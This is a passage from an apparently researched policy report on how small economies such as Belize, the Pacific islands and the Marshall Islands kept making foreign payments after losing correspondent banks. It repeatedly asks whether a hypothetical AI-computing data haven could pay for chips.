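Besides its offshore banks, Belize had 63,478 international business companies on its register in 2015. A government agency also licensed securities dealers, currency traders and other financial firms, most of which had no physical presence in the country. Chow and El Khoury found that the agency supervised these firms poorly and that information about who really owned the companies was often missing or out of date. A correspondent bank that questioned a payment from one of these companies might not have got an answer.

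Belize's domestic banks could not easily separate themselves from offshore banking, because three of them had offshore affiliates. The offshore banks held about a fifth of the financial system's assets but handled about 70% of the value of foreign payments in mid-2015. For correspondent banks, they increased both the revenue from serving Belize and the risk of a penalty. Closing them would have reduced that risk but also removed much of the revenue. A data haven that paid its suppliers through local banks would create the same trade-off.

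The offshore business shrank anyway, with the number of registered companies falling by a third to 42,392 by August 2018. Chow and El Khoury suggest that stricter ownership rules and foreign banks' reluctance to open accounts for Belizean companies both contributed.

### Paying a foreign supplier in 2016

Vasquez interviewed banks, credit unions, importers, exporters and money-transfer firms in September 2016. Few of them could supply statistics, so most of his evidence is anecdotal, but it is the most detailed account of what happened to individual payments.

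Part of the trouble was that the banking system's main source of foreign currency was a bank that had lost its correspondents and could no longer sell that currency to importers or make payments with it. The banks that could still pay abroad ran short of dollars and rationed them, serving customers with loans and overdrafts first while others waited up to a week. One company had relied on the bank without correspondents for 70% of its foreign currency, and its other banks could not make up the difference. In October 2016 the central bank reallocated the equivalent of $30 million from banks with a surplus to banks with a shortage.

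Some importers bought US dollars on the parallel market instead of from a bank. They paid 2.07 to 2.10 Belize dollars for each US dollar, compared with about 2.04 at a bank including taxes and fees, so their imports cost about 1.5% to 3% more.

The delays and fees Vasquez collected vary considerably by group. The fees below are in US dollars, converted at the official rate of two Belize dollars to one US dollar.

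| | Before the withdrawals | September 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private payment sent with the central bank's help | 1–2 days | Up to 2 weeks |
| Average payment to a foreign supplier (chamber of commerce survey) | About 3 days | At least a week |
| Notice needed for a credit union's transfer | 1 day | 3 weeks |
| Clearing a credit union's US dollar cheque | About 2 weeks | 3–4 months |
| Transfer fee reported by many importers | $45 | $150–250 at some banks |
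| Transfer fee for credit unions | $15 | About $88–100 |

The fees were a minor cost for anyone buying expensive equipment. An extra $200 would add 0.2% to the price of a $100,000 generator. Delays did more damage, because suppliers who had been shipping on credit began to demand payment in advance, and importers lost discounts. In one case a foreign bank's higher fee left a payment less than $100 short, and the supplier held up the shipment. Importers who paid in advance often sent round sums that matched no invoice, so the suppliers' banks became suspicious and asked more questions.

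One major importer prioritized payments for staples, and a local business said one of its suppliers could not get the food it needed from abroad. But neither Vasquez nor the two IMF studies report a general shortage of goods or a blocked fuel purchase. Importers or officials would probably have mentioned a serious problem with fuel, because it is such an urgent import.

Alleyne and colleagues found that major credit card companies helped keep payments going, some by raising their card limits, so businesses could pay by card for things they had previously bought by bank transfer or on credit.

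Money-transfer firms fared worse. At least two banks closed such firms' accounts, four agents in southern Belize shut down, and a Mexican partner stopped handling transfers to and from Belize in August 2016. The Mexican route had carried only about $80,000 a month out of Belize and $10,000 in, but poorer customers had used it to pay for schooling and medical care.

The firms that suffered least had bank accounts abroad. A major exporter told Vasquez that the withdrawals had not directly harmed it, because it collected dollars from its buyers and paid its suppliers through its own overseas accounts. Tourism businesses also seem to have kept more of their money abroad, since visitor numbers rose by about 16% in 2016 but the foreign currency that tourism brought into Belize rose by only about 1%. Small farmers didn't have this option, and growers of one crop fell behind on their loans when payments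 arrived late through a credit union.

### Replacements and detours

By 2017 every Belizean bank had at least two correspondents again. Chow and El Khoury find that the number of institutions providing correspondent services to at least one bank in the country rose from 15 in mid-2015 to 19 at the end of 2017. But the number of large banks among them, those that regulators class as important to the whole financial system, fell from five to two, and smaller banks and payment companies replaced them. The 83% loss therefore does not mean that Belize was left with a sixth of its former capacity to make payments.

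The main provider of new relationships was a British bank that acted as an intermediary between Belizean banks and a large American one. It inspected the Belizean banks on site and vouched for their controls to the American bank. This arrangement, a form of nested account, eases the fixed-cost problem Mottley described because one specialist can check several small banks for a correspondent that would not visit them itself.

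At one time or another, a Belizean business could use at least six routes to pay a foreign supplier:

| Route | Path of the payment | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian-owned bank | Local office → parent's network → supplier's bank | Could run short of dollars |
| Central bank | Importer's bank → central bank → American correspondent → supplier's bank | Slow, and put the central bank's own account at risk |
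| British intermediary | Importer's bank → British bank → American bank → supplier's bank | Several banks depended on it |
| Small foreign bank or payment company | Importer's bank → replacement correspondent → supplier's bank | Often limited to transfers, sometimes with a monthly cap |
| Credit card | Card issuer → card network → supplier's bank | Credit limit |
| Importer's own account abroad | Foreign bank → supplier's bank | Only open to firms that had such an account |

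The central bank gave the banks valuable but risky help by carrying a limited number of payments through its own American account at no charge. It also had to check the underlying customers, using staff who normally supervised the banks. One of the two correspondents it lost was the one carrying these payments. Vasquez reports that the closures of the central bank's accounts had nothing to do with compliance, and he counts four original correspondents rather than five. Whatever the cause, a government that lends its own account to private banks may be unable to pay its own foreign bills if that account is closed. By August 2016 the central bank had cut its help back to clearing cheques, and it stopped that in 2017.

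Prices fell once the replacements were working. At one domestic bank, the fee for a transfer rose from about $100 in 2015 to $300 in 2016, then fell to $30–40 by 2018, below its pre-crisis level. The bank's own costs did not fall similarly. Chow and El Khoury put the fee for maintaining accounts with correspondents at about $140,000 in 2016 and $145,000 in 2017. They also cite a UN study that estimated the cost of strengthening compliance since mid-2015 at $0.5 million to $2 million.

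The new arrangements were fragile. Two small banks handled about half of Belize's dollar payments in 2017. One of them and a payment company handled about 90% of its euro payments. The euro's share of total payments had more than tripled as banks looked for alternatives to the dollar. If one of these firms had left, several Belizean banks would have lost a main payment route at the same time. If a correspondent had failed, a Belizean bank with an account there would probably have lost some of its money. Some of the replacement banks were less well capitalized than the Belizean banks they served, and the payment companies did not have to meet bank capital rules.

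### What the payment totals can and cannot settle

Chow and El Khoury worked with the central bank to gather accounting data from Belize's banks on the number of accounts and correspondents, the currencies, and the number and value of payments. Incoming and outgoing payments through correspondents totaled 260% of Belize's GDP in 2015 and slightly less than 240% in 2016. Their value then rose from $4.3 billion to $4.5 billion in 2017.

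Payments into the country rose by 10% that year, which accounts for nearly all of the increase, so outgoing payments, including those for imports, must have been roughly flat. But domestic banks' share of the total rose from 30% in mid-2015 to 40% at the end of 2017. Belizean importers use domestic banks, so their payments probably held up better than the total.

This can only be an inference, because the data do not record what each payment was for, so a fuel purchase looks the same as a transfer by an offshore bank's client. The totals also leave out anything that Belizean firms paid from accounts abroad or with dollars from the parallel market. None of the three studies of Belize compares total imports before and after the loss of correspondent banks.

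Much more alarming numbers for Belize come from a simulation. Alleyne and colleagues describe a "high stress" scenario for 2017 to 2021 in which imports are lower by about 25% of GDP and annual growth is lower by about five percentage points. They assume that the remaining banks could process only 30% of the payments affected by the closures and that trade would fall in proportion, which means most importers would not find another way to pay. Belize's importers did find other ways, so the scenario is a warning about the economic damage from complete failure rather than a description of what happened.

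### The rest of the Caribbean

No other Caribbean country lost as much as Belize. In September 2016 the IMF sent a questionnaire to the region's central banks, which passed it on to commercial banks and combined the answers. Fourteen countries replied, and only five of them had fewer correspondent relationships in total than five years earlier. Alleyne and colleagues report the results below. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union is a group of small islands that share a central bank.

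| | Banks with fewer correspondents | Rise in customers' fees | Central bank's view of the overall effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belize | 75% | Yes, no figure | Moderate |
| Guyana | 50% | 7–100% | Moderate |
| Bahamas | 38% | 8–186% | Low |
| Jamaica | 33% | 2–66% | Low |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 17% | 20–60% | Low |
| Suriname | No figure | 0.5–30% | Moderate |
| Eastern Caribbean Currency Union | 0–100%, depending on the country | 2–25% | Moderate |

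Alleyne and colleagues conclude that the economic damage was limited but that services had become more expensive and some customers had lost access. Payment delays grew by three days in Guyana and by two to seven days in Suriname. Foreign-owned banks seem to have been almost entirely unaffected. In the Bahamas, for instance, Canadian-owned banks held almost 70% of the banking system's assets and lost no correspondents. Local banks protected their remaining correspondent accounts by dropping customers whom correspondents might dislike, including money-transfer firms, credit unions and online gambling companies, some of which looked for a bank in Asia.

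The survey probably understates the harm. It covered only domestic banks, although offshore banks suffered most. In some of the smaller islands, only a few banks answered. Central banks also had to judge the effect on the economy without hearing directly from importers, and Vasquez's interviews suggest that importers in Belize would have been more concerned.

Losses continued after the survey, and by 2020 the twelve jurisdictions in Mottley's figures had lost an average of just over a third of their correspondent relationships. The region's formal standing has improved since she testified in 2022. Barbados has left FATF's grey list, and in late 2026 the only Caribbean islands on it are Haiti and the British Virgin Islands.

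Caribbean governments in 2026 have dealt with much of the formal criticism, but this may not bring many correspondents back. The region's banks still send too few payments to be attractive customers. Alleyne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a Caribbean country's ratings for anti-money-laundering rules and its loss of correspondent business, and many of Belize's correspondents left just after monitoring of the country ended.

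### What happened to exporters in emerging Europe

The Caribbean studies rely on totals and opinions. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) instead examines how losing a correspondent bank affects individual firms, using evidence from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. Correspondents were leaving these countries too, especially after June 2014, when American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas a record $8.9 billion for violating sanctions. The worst closures in Belize came about a year later.

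The researchers used surveys of 23 local banks to find out when each had lost correspondents, and mapped the banks' branches. They then looked at exporting firms in towns with at least one branch of a bank that had lost a correspondent. They matched each firm with a similar exporter in the same country and industry, in a town where no surveyed bank had yet lost one. The matched sample had 23,751 firms. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, any gap that opened after the loss is its effect.

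| Outcome, compared with similar firms in unaffected towns | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of exporting, in the year of the loss | 3.8 percentage points lower |
| Probability of exporting, four years later | 35.2 percentage points lower |
| Export revenue, two years later | 53% lower |
| Number of employees, within a year | 3.3% lower |
| Number of employees, four years later | 11.8% lower |

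Firms sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports. The effects are surprisingly large, given that a town counted as affected if just one of its banks had lost one correspondent, and a firm there might not have been that bank's customer. On average, though, about 60% of the branches in an affected town belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent. The researchers also linked firms directly to their main banks and found a slightly larger immediate effect of 5.1 percentage points.

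The two groups of firms had similar trends before the losses under the researchers' main method, but an alternative method found small differences. This is a reason to trust the direction of the results more than their exact size. A later version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, also called *Broken Relationships* and forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, reaches the same broad conclusions. It adds that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed down.

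Borchert and colleagues have only a rougher comparison for imports, covering 17 countries in the year before and the year after the BNP Paribas fine. Import growth fell by 24 percentage points more in the countries that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few, and export growth fell by 8 points more. The countries in the first group had lost only 19% of their correspondents on average, far less than Belize.

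Belize's payments show no sign of the collapse in imports that a direct reading of that result would predict. One possible explanation is that the regression counts each combination of industry and trading partner as one observation, so a tiny trade flow weighs as much as a large one. If small flows stopped while large ones continued, average growth could fall steeply without much change in total imports. The comparison also depends on differences between just 17 countries in a year when much else was changing in the region, including the value of the dollar and trade with Russia and Ukraine. The researchers tried to allow for both and got similar results.

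The firm-level findings apply better to the Caribbean. Small firms in Croatia and Belize both depend on a local bank, and both may struggle to switch banks when theirs can no longer pay or collect money abroad. The European results also suggest that the IMF judged the Caribbean too early, because the harm to exporters grew for four years and the IMF surveyed the region within about a year of Belize's worst losses. But the estimates are weak evidence about large companies with their own accounts abroad, and the Belizean exporter that used such accounts reported no direct harm.

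### Why imports kept arriving

Belize kept importing after losing most of its correspondent relationships because a few accounts can carry many payments. The country still earned dollars from exports and tourism. Once banks could move those dollars to a working account, importers could pay their suppliers, though later and at a higher price. The central bank, the card companies and the Canadian-owned bank kept payments going until replacement correspondents arrived.

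It also helped that correspondents were worried about Belize's offshore companies and the quality of its banks' controls, and did not object to imports such as food and irrigation equipment. A small foreign bank could therefore take over the business that a large one had dropped. If large American banks refused to handle payments for AI chips going to a data haven, a replacement like the British intermediary would be much less useful, because the intermediary's payments still had to pass through a large American bank.

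Transfer caps would also slow large purchases, even if every bank approved them. Two correspondents of one domestic bank in Belize capped its transfers at $13 million and $37 million a month, or $50 million in total. At that rate, the bank would need 20 months to pay for $1 billion of chips and could send nothing for its other customers in the meantime. The caps would not apply to a foreign company that owned the chips and paid for them from an account in New York.

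## The Pacific islands since 2011: fewer banks, more payments

Belize lost most of its correspondent relationships in about a year and soon found replacements, but the Pacific islands have lost theirs gradually, without a comparable recovery. The 2023 study for the Pacific Islands Forum covers eleven countries and territories. In each, the number of foreign counterparties (banks abroad that exchange SWIFT payment messages with local banks) fell by at least 41% between 2011 and 2022, while the number of payments rose.

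| Change, 2011–2022 | Foreign counterparties | Number of payments | Value of payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook Islands | −71% | +9% | −87% |
| Fiji | −66% | +43% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |
| New Caledonia | −60% | +0.1% | −16% |
| Solomon Islands | −57% | +30% | +641% |
| Papua New Guinea | −56% | +126% | −26% |
| Samoa | −52% | +39% | +278% |
| Tuvalu | −50% | +30% | +91% |
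| Tonga | −49% | +28% | −33% |
| French Polynesia | −48% | +47% | −11% |
| Kiribati | −41% | +68% | +13,298% |

The World Bank's *Safeguarding financial lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) puts the regional loss at 60%, double the world average. The simple average of the eleven figures above is 56%.

### How payments grew while banks left

Suppose an island's banks deal with ten foreign banks, each handling 1,000 payments a year. If six leave and the other four take over their payments, the number of foreign banks falls by 60% while the number of payments stays at 10,000. If customers then send 40% more payments, the total rises to 14,000, and each of the four handles 3,500.

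In Tonga and New Caledonia, the average counterparty handled about 2.5 times as many payments in 2022 as in 2011, and in Papua New Guinea about five times as many. The value handled per counterparty also rose everywhere in the Pacific data except the Cook Islands, although Tonga's increase of about 31% was barely above US inflation. The banks that stayed therefore have more revenue to set against their fixed compliance costs, which is a reason to expect withdrawals to slow. But the next closure will interrupt more payments than an earlier one would have.

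Papua New Guinea's banks exchanged more than twice as many payments in 2022, but their total value was a quarter lower, so the average payment shrank by about two thirds. More small transfers from workers abroad or the departure of a few large clients could have caused this, but the study does not show which happened.

Kiribati's figure probably doesn't reflect a boom in trade. It means that the value of payments was about 134 times higher in 2022 than in 2011, while their number rose by only 68%, so the average payment would have grown about eightyfold. An incomplete figure for 2011 or a few very large government transfers seem more likely explanations. The Solomon Islands' figure of 641% needs similar caution.

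### Why the remaining banks are hard to count

SWIFT has exact numbers for each country but keeps most of them confidential. The IMF and some other international agencies have access to them. A central bank can buy its own country's figures but may not share them. SWIFT would not release the numbers for the Pacific Islands Forum's study. It has published limited data four times through a BIS committee, usually as a single percentage change since 2011 for each country. The World Bank team also had yearly figures for six countries from 2016 to 2019 and estimated the rest by interpolating and comparing countries.

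The team also sent Forum members a questionnaire, but only three replied, and none supplied data on correspondent relationships. Two said the loss of these relationships had delayed payments and raised costs. The third saw no discernible effect and blamed its difficulties on the structure of its economy.

It is also not always clear how close a country is to losing its last correspondent relationship. Tuvalu lost half of its counterparties, but it had one correspondent relationship left according to an IMF document from March 2023, and three according to another from July. Even the number of local banks is uncertain. According to the study, Tonga had four banks in 2023, 25% more than in 2011, which would mean it started with 3.2. The figures for four other countries have the same problem, perhaps because the two columns come from different sources.

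The Pacific Islands Forum is now trying to collect its own data. Fiji, the Marshall Islands, Samoa and Tonga are testing a common reporting form, but by the end of 2025 only Samoa had finished testing it, according to the Forum's progress report for that year. Talks with SWIFT about access to its records were still under way.

### Which banks lost their dollar accounts

A country can lose many counterparties without losing much access. Fiji lost two thirds of its counterparties, but the IMF reported in late 2021 that the country did not appear to be under significant pressure. Samoa lost only about half, yet both of its domestic banks lost their US dollar accounts in 2021. Two of Tonga's smaller banks also lost theirs around that time.

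Foreign ownership explains part of the difference, as it did in the Caribbean. The Solomon Islands lost 57% of their counterparties, but the IMF called the pressure there muted, partly because most of the commercial banks are subsidiaries of foreign banks.

A Samoan importer whose bank had lost its dollar account could move to a foreign-owned bank, if that bank wanted the business. National payment totals do not show this switch, because the importer's payments still leave Samoa.

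The causes the IMF lists for Samoa include low profits, weak supervision and the reputation of the country's offshore sector. For Vanuatu, where domestic banks suffered most, they include the offshore centre and a programme that sells citizenship to foreigners. Banks that served ordinary residents were therefore losing correspondent accounts partly because of things their governments sold abroad. A data haven could have the same effect if correspondent banks distrusted it, even if it never used a local bank.

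Large payments would attract more attention than most of the payments the region's banks handle now. The study for the Pacific Islands Forum describes an IMF proposal to sort countries partly by their ratio of exports to remittances (money sent home by workers abroad), because small transfers are much less vulnerable to laundering. Australia's financial intelligence agency examined remittances from Australia to the islands in 2017 and rated the overall risk low. An island bank that mostly handles family transfers of a few hundred dollars would look very different to a correspondent bank if it began sending $50 million at a time for chips.

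### What happened to exports and remittances

The study uses a regression on data pooled across countries and years to test whether the loss of counterparties explains changes in exports as a share of GDP. The regression controls for the pandemic, natural disasters, exchange rates, growth in the main trading partners and the prices of the main exports. The study reports a strongly significant effect and concludes that the loss of correspondents affected export performance.

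This evidence is weaker than it sounds because much of the yearly series on counterparties consists of the World Bank team's own estimates. Falling exports may also cause banks to leave, which would produce the same correlation.

Even the direction of the effect is hard to confirm. In its export regression, the study reports a negative coefficient on the "change in CBR" (correspondent banking relationships). In its separate regression on remittance costs, a negative coefficient on the same phrase means that costs rise when relationships disappear. If the phrase has the same meaning in both regressions, exports did better where relationships disappeared. The export regression probably uses the size of the decline instead, which would reverse the meaning, but the main text does not say so. The firm-level study by Borchert and colleagues remains better evidence that exporters suffer.

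The link to remittance costs was barely significant, and the study draws no firm conclusion from it. Costs fell while banks were leaving. The cost of sending $200 to Fiji fell from 13.6% of the sum (about $27) in 2011 to 7.4% (about $15) in 2022. Costs also fell in Samoa and Tonga. In Vanuatu they rose to 14.6% in 2016, then fell to 9.1% by 2022. According to the study, the steepest increase came while Vanuatu was on FATF's grey list.

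The study attributes part of the general fall in costs to online and mobile services and to the growing share of money-transfer firms. The loss of correspondent banks may still have kept costs from falling further. People sending money to India or the Philippines paid less than 5% of the amount sent in 2022.

One of the cheaper services reduces the number of payments that have to cross a border. A Tongan in New Zealand buys a voucher in New Zealand dollars, and the Tonga Development Bank credits the recipient in Tongan currency. The World Bank puts the cost at less than 4% on a transfer of $200. The system suits small payments into Tonga but would not help much with a large dollar payment out, because the bank would collect Australian and New Zealand dollars a few hundred at a time.

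### The World Bank's back-up bank

A bank that loses a correspondent normally needs six to nine months to arrange a new one, according to the World Bank's plan of July 2024. If the lost account was the country's last in US dollars, its importers might have no local way to pay in dollars during that time. The World Bank and the Forum therefore want to hire a back-up correspondent in advance. The plan works as follows:

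1. The Forum, on behalf of the participating countries, hires a bank to act as the service provider. The project subsidizes its services.
2. The provider checks which local financial institutions would be eligible. They must meet agreed compliance standards, including anti-money-laundering rules. A new index will help it judge them, running from 0 for no correspondent relationships to 10 for excellent coverage in key currencies.
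3. A country loses its last correspondent relationship in a key currency, or is about to lose it. This is the trigger.
4. The provider signs contracts with the eligible institutions at short notice and begins making their payments.
5. The service ends when a commercial correspondent or a regional arrangement can take over.

An importer's payment would then go from the island bank to the provider and on to the supplier's bank. The subsidy supports the provider's service, but the importer still pays for the goods. The subsidy in effect covers the correspondent's loss on serving a small country, which was $1.3 million a year in the earlier invented example.

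The trigger is strict enough that Samoa's domestic banks would probably not have set it off in 2021, because other banks in the country seem to have kept their dollar access. The Pacific Islands Forum's progress report describes the trigger more loosely, giving the loss of "a correspondent banking relationship in a key currency" as an example, so the final rules may be less strict than the plan.

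### Why the budget is both $68 million and $77 million

The July 2024 plan had a budget of $77 million for eight countries. A month later the World Bank approved $68 million for seven of them: Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Samoa, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu (World Bank, 2024). The Solomon Islands joined in June 2025 with $9 million (World Bank, 2025), which brought the total back to $77 million.

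The original plan also divided its $77 million into $68 million of grants and $9 million of credit, a loan from the World Bank's fund for low-income countries. These amounts match the later figures but are unrelated to them. The approved $68 million included both grants and credit, and the Solomon Islands' $9 million was half grant and half credit.

The eight countries each committed $9 million, for a total of $72 million. The other $5 million may be for the Forum itself, since the plan lists it as a borrower, but the published figures do not confirm this. The Forum's progress report for 2025 still lists seven countries and $68 million. By June 2026, *Pacific advances efforts to strengthen banking links* (Ganivatu, 2026) listed eight countries. Papua New Guinea is also expected to join.

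### Did the Forum sign the contract?

The Pacific Islands Forum invited banks to express interest in June 2025. Four applied, and three reached negotiations. The Forum planned to finalize a contract with one bank by June 2026.

The project was running late by then. It had become effective only in April 2025, and by the end of that year it had used 0.6% of its budget, mostly to set up an office in Fiji. It also missed its 2025 target to have the emergency service ready, with agreed eligibility rules, a working index and a provider.

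The public record does not show that the contract was signed on time. The project's steering committee discussed the search for a provider when it met in the Marshall Islands in June 2026, according to Fiji Sun's *Pacific leaders move to protect international banking links*. PINA's *Forum expands effort to tackle Correspondent Banking challenges across Pacific* (2026) reports that the Forum's secretary general, Baron Waqa, said the project office was now fully established and things seemed to be going "quite well". PINA also reported that a group of officials and donors that oversees the region's banking plans discussed service providers again on 24 July. None of these accounts mentions a signature, so a government could not safely have counted on the back-up in mid-2026.

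### Pooling the region's payments

The proposed Pacific Payments Mechanism is meant to be the permanent solution. The World Bank describes it as a network of banks and other firms that share services and follow common standards. It would combine the payments of many small countries to give a correspondent bank enough business. Payments from Tuvalu and Kiribati alone might not interest an international bank, but they could if combined with those from Fiji, Samoa and the other countries.

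The invented figures used earlier can illustrate the possible savings. In that example, a correspondent needed a margin of 0.375% to break even on the tiny country. If, optimistically, a correspondent could monitor a pool of eight such countries for the same $1 million it spent on monitoring one, expected penalties would total $4 million and payments $3.2 billion, and the margin needed would fall to about 0.16%.

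But pooling also spreads one member's risk to the others. Suppose one of the eight hosts a data haven that adds $1 billion a year of payments and makes a penalty ten times as likely in that country. The pool's break-even margin rises to about 0.23%. That is still well below the 0.43% the host country would face alone, but its seven neighbours now pay almost half as much again as they would without the data haven, so they would have a good reason to keep the data haven's payments out of the pool.

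The mechanism is far from operating. In September 2025 the World Bank expected the feasibility study by early 2026, but at the end of 2025 the Forum was still choosing a firm to write it. Officials were still discussing the study in July 2026.

Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the United States have proposed principles for the mechanism's design, attached to the *Co-Chairs’ Summary of the 3rd Japan-Pacific Islands Finance Ministers’ Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Finance, 2026). The four countries suggest starting with a basic version, recovering costs from users and supporting the correspondent relationships that still work instead of replacing them. The principles do not cover how the mechanism should treat a member whose business the others find too risky.

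An earlier regional project suggests that agreeing on common rules will be hard. The islands' central banks considered a shared system for checking customers' identities electronically but decided not to go ahead. The World Bank attributes this partly to the difficulty of aligning laws and data protection standards. Several countries are developing national systems instead.

### Australia's guarantee to ANZ, and China's banks

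Australia has also supported the foreign-owned banks that much of the region relies on. In 2025 its government agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of the Pacific business of ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, and in return ANZ agreed to stay in nine countries for ten years. PINA reported that an Australian speaker at a regional meeting called access to safe and stable banking one of Australia's "highest priorities in the region".

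The guarantee addresses the risk that a head office will leave a small market, as Bendigo did in Nauru. Importers who bank with ANZ can expect to keep using the dollar accounts of ANZ's parent. But ANZ can stay in a country and still turn customers away. It has to follow anti-money-laundering rules, and it may decide that a data haven is not worth the compliance work.

Competition with China helps explain Australia's interest. Chinese banks have so far made only a modest entry, judging by the study for the Pacific Islands Forum, which records that Bank of China opened a representative office in Papua New Guinea in June 2023. Such an office normally promotes the parent bank and cannot take deposits or make payments, so it does not give importers a new way to pay. In Nauru, Bank of China lost out to an Australian bank.

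A full Chinese branch would matter more, because a customer could pay a Chinese supplier in yuan without any bank in New York being involved. That would make it harder for American banks to stop the purchase. A dollar payment would normally still have to pass through a bank subject to American law, possibly the Chinese bank's own New York office. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking reflected a related concern, that banks' withdrawals could encourage countries to depend less on the dollar.

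### Would a data haven qualify for help?

The World Bank scheme's published eligibility rules do not mention computing. An island bank would have to show that the trigger had occurred and that it met the compliance standards. A state that allowed unregulated AI computing but supervised its banks well could therefore qualify under these rules. Participants at the Australian Treasury's *Pacific Banking Forum* (2024) likewise tied access to the global economy to effective anti-money-laundering controls, but set no similar condition about other regulation.

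In practice it would be harder, because the state would have to belong to the scheme and its last correspondent banking link in a key currency would have to be at risk. The service provider would then have to accept the state's banks. It might refuse, because it is an international bank with its own reputation and correspondents to protect, and the subsidy might not cover a large fine. The plan also includes exit criteria, so a country could later lose its eligibility.

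The scheme's supporters could also influence how it is used. The World Bank lists Australia, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States as contributors. These governments would be unlikely to support payments for a data haven's chips if the haven existed to escape rules they wanted to enforce. They might be more willing to maintain payments for food, medicine and household fuel, since cutting those off would mostly hurt people who had no part in the haven.

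The provider could then carry the island's ordinary payments but refuse those for the AI cluster. If the cluster's owner paid for the chips from abroad instead, the island would still risk losing its correspondent banks, and donors would cover part of the cost of replacing them. A government that expected this help might be more willing to host the cluster.

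## The Marshall Islands: a national cryptocurrency and the last dollar bank

In 2018 the Marshall Islands passed a law to issue its own cryptocurrency, when its only domestic bank had one US correspondent left. A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send to each other without a bank, using a shared record of who owns what, called a blockchain. The IMF warned that the new currency could lead the country to lose its last correspondent. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people and uses the US dollar. It had no central bank in 2018, so it could not fall back on a central bank's American account as Belize did.

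### What the government hoped to earn

The law made the currency, the Sovereign or SOV, legal tender alongside the dollar, so residents could use it to pay debts and taxes. The finance ministry would issue it, and Neema, an Israeli start-up, would develop the software, pay for the launch and run the first public sale. *Republic of the Marshall Islands Selected Issues* (Hunter, Schwarz and Pampolina, 2018), a study for the IMF, describes the organizer as having limited experience of finance.

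The government and the start-up would each have received half of the first 24 million SOV, and the government would have sold 6 million of its share. At the target price of $50, this would have raised $300 million, more than the country's annual GDP. The start-up's half would have been worth $600 million on paper. But nobody promised to exchange SOV for dollars, so the price would have depended on what buyers thought it was worth.

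The government wanted the money because it expected American aid to shrink. Under a treaty called the Compact of Free Association, the United States had promised grants averaging $36 million a year, roughly a fifth of GDP, until 2023.

To deter criminals, the law required identity checks on all users, with their identities stored on the blockchain in encrypted form. Hunter and colleagues point out that the law did not define a user or specify who would do the checks. They expected most trading to take place abroad, where the Marshall Islands would have little control.

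Nir Yaacobi of the SOV Foundation argued that the SOV complied with all banking regulation because it was the national currency of a sovereign country. Gerard (2021), in *The Marshall Islands SOV cryptocurrency the saga winds down*, doubted that this would convince the people who needed convincing. His doubt seems justified, because a state's power to decide what counts as money within its borders doesn't let it force a bank in Honolulu to keep an account open.

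### The bank's last US account

The Bank of Marshall Islands had five branches and served much of the population. Two of its dollar correspondents withdrew in 2007, leaving only First Hawaiian Bank, then a subsidiary of BNP Paribas.

BNP Paribas's 2014 settlement with American authorities included a record fine and a two-year ban on clearing dollars for other banks. The ban also covered BNP's subsidiaries, so BNP told one of them, First Hawaiian, to drop its foreign respondent banks. In October 2014 First Hawaiian told the Bank of Marshall Islands that it would close its account by the end of the year.

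American agencies intervened, citing the treaty and the strategic importance of the Marshall Islands, where the United States has a military base on Kwajalein Atoll. BNP agreed to keep the account open until the island bank found another correspondent, and required quarterly progress reports. The bank was still looking in 2018. Other US banks had turned it down over costs, profits and concerns about how the country managed risk.

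The original threat to close the account arose from BNP's sanctions violations and came more than three years before the SOV law, so the SOV did not cause it.

Closing the account would have hurt some customers much more than others. An importer in Majuro, the capital, could have tried to move its business to the local branch of the Bank of Guam, a US-regulated bank with direct access to US payment systems. But Marshallese workers at the Kwajalein base received their wages through the Bank of Marshall Islands. The Bank of Guam had no branch on the atoll, and policy barred the American bank on the base from taking Marshallese customers.

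### How one law raises the risk of every payment

A correspondent bank judges an island bank partly by the country it works in. The Marshall Islands has an offshore registry for foreign companies and ships, which listed as many as 30,000 non-resident entities in 2010. The government expected $7.5 million from the ship registry in its 2018 budget. The Bank of Marshall Islands refused to deal with any of these companies, but Hunter and colleagues still count the registries as a risk to the country's reputation, and therefore to the bank's access to correspondent banks.

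The SOV would have been even harder for the bank to avoid. A borrower could have repaid a loan in SOV, and a shopkeeper could have sold SOV for dollars and deposited them. First Hawaiian would then have seen an ordinary dollar transfer from the Bank of Marshall Islands, without knowing whether the money came from shop sales or from SOV that a criminal had bought abroad. First Hawaiian would have had to ask more questions about all the bank's payments or accept a higher chance of a penalty.

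In the earlier invented example, a correspondent needs a margin of 0.375% to break even on a tiny country. If a new currency doubled the chance of a penalty without adding any payments, the break-even margin would rise to 0.5%. The correspondent would then have to earn $500 instead of $375 on a $100,000 generator payment, even if the importer had never owned any SOV.

Hunter and colleagues concluded that merely passing the law had increased the pressure on the First Hawaiian account. They also thought the currency might affect the Bank of Guam's decisions about the country. They cite no statement from either bank, so both conclusions seem to be the IMF's judgement of how a cautious bank would react.

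### The SOV never appeared, and the account survived

The government said it would issue the SOV only after the United States had approved its use in the American financial system. It never issued the currency, and the Human Rights Foundation's *Marshall Islands CBDC Tracker* concludes that nobody appears to have built it. In August 2025 the country repealed the SOV law as part of an act setting up a monetary authority, according to the IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2025).

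When the IMF visited that month, one domestic bank still had a US correspondent, and a US-based bank still had a branch in the country. In the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the government calls the correspondent relationship stable but fragile and welcomes progress on the World Bank's back-up scheme.

Indirect evidence suggests that dollars kept arriving in 2026. Since November 2025 the government has paid every resident citizen a quarterly basic income from a trust fund set up under the treaty with the United States. Giff Johnson, a journalist in Majuro, put the payment of 28 May at $8.2 million for more than 40,000 people. Recipients can have the money deposited directly in their bank accounts. The Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment distributed* reports that far fewer recipients collected cheques in the next round.

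No bank is known to have left because of the SOV law. But the currency never went on sale, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had.

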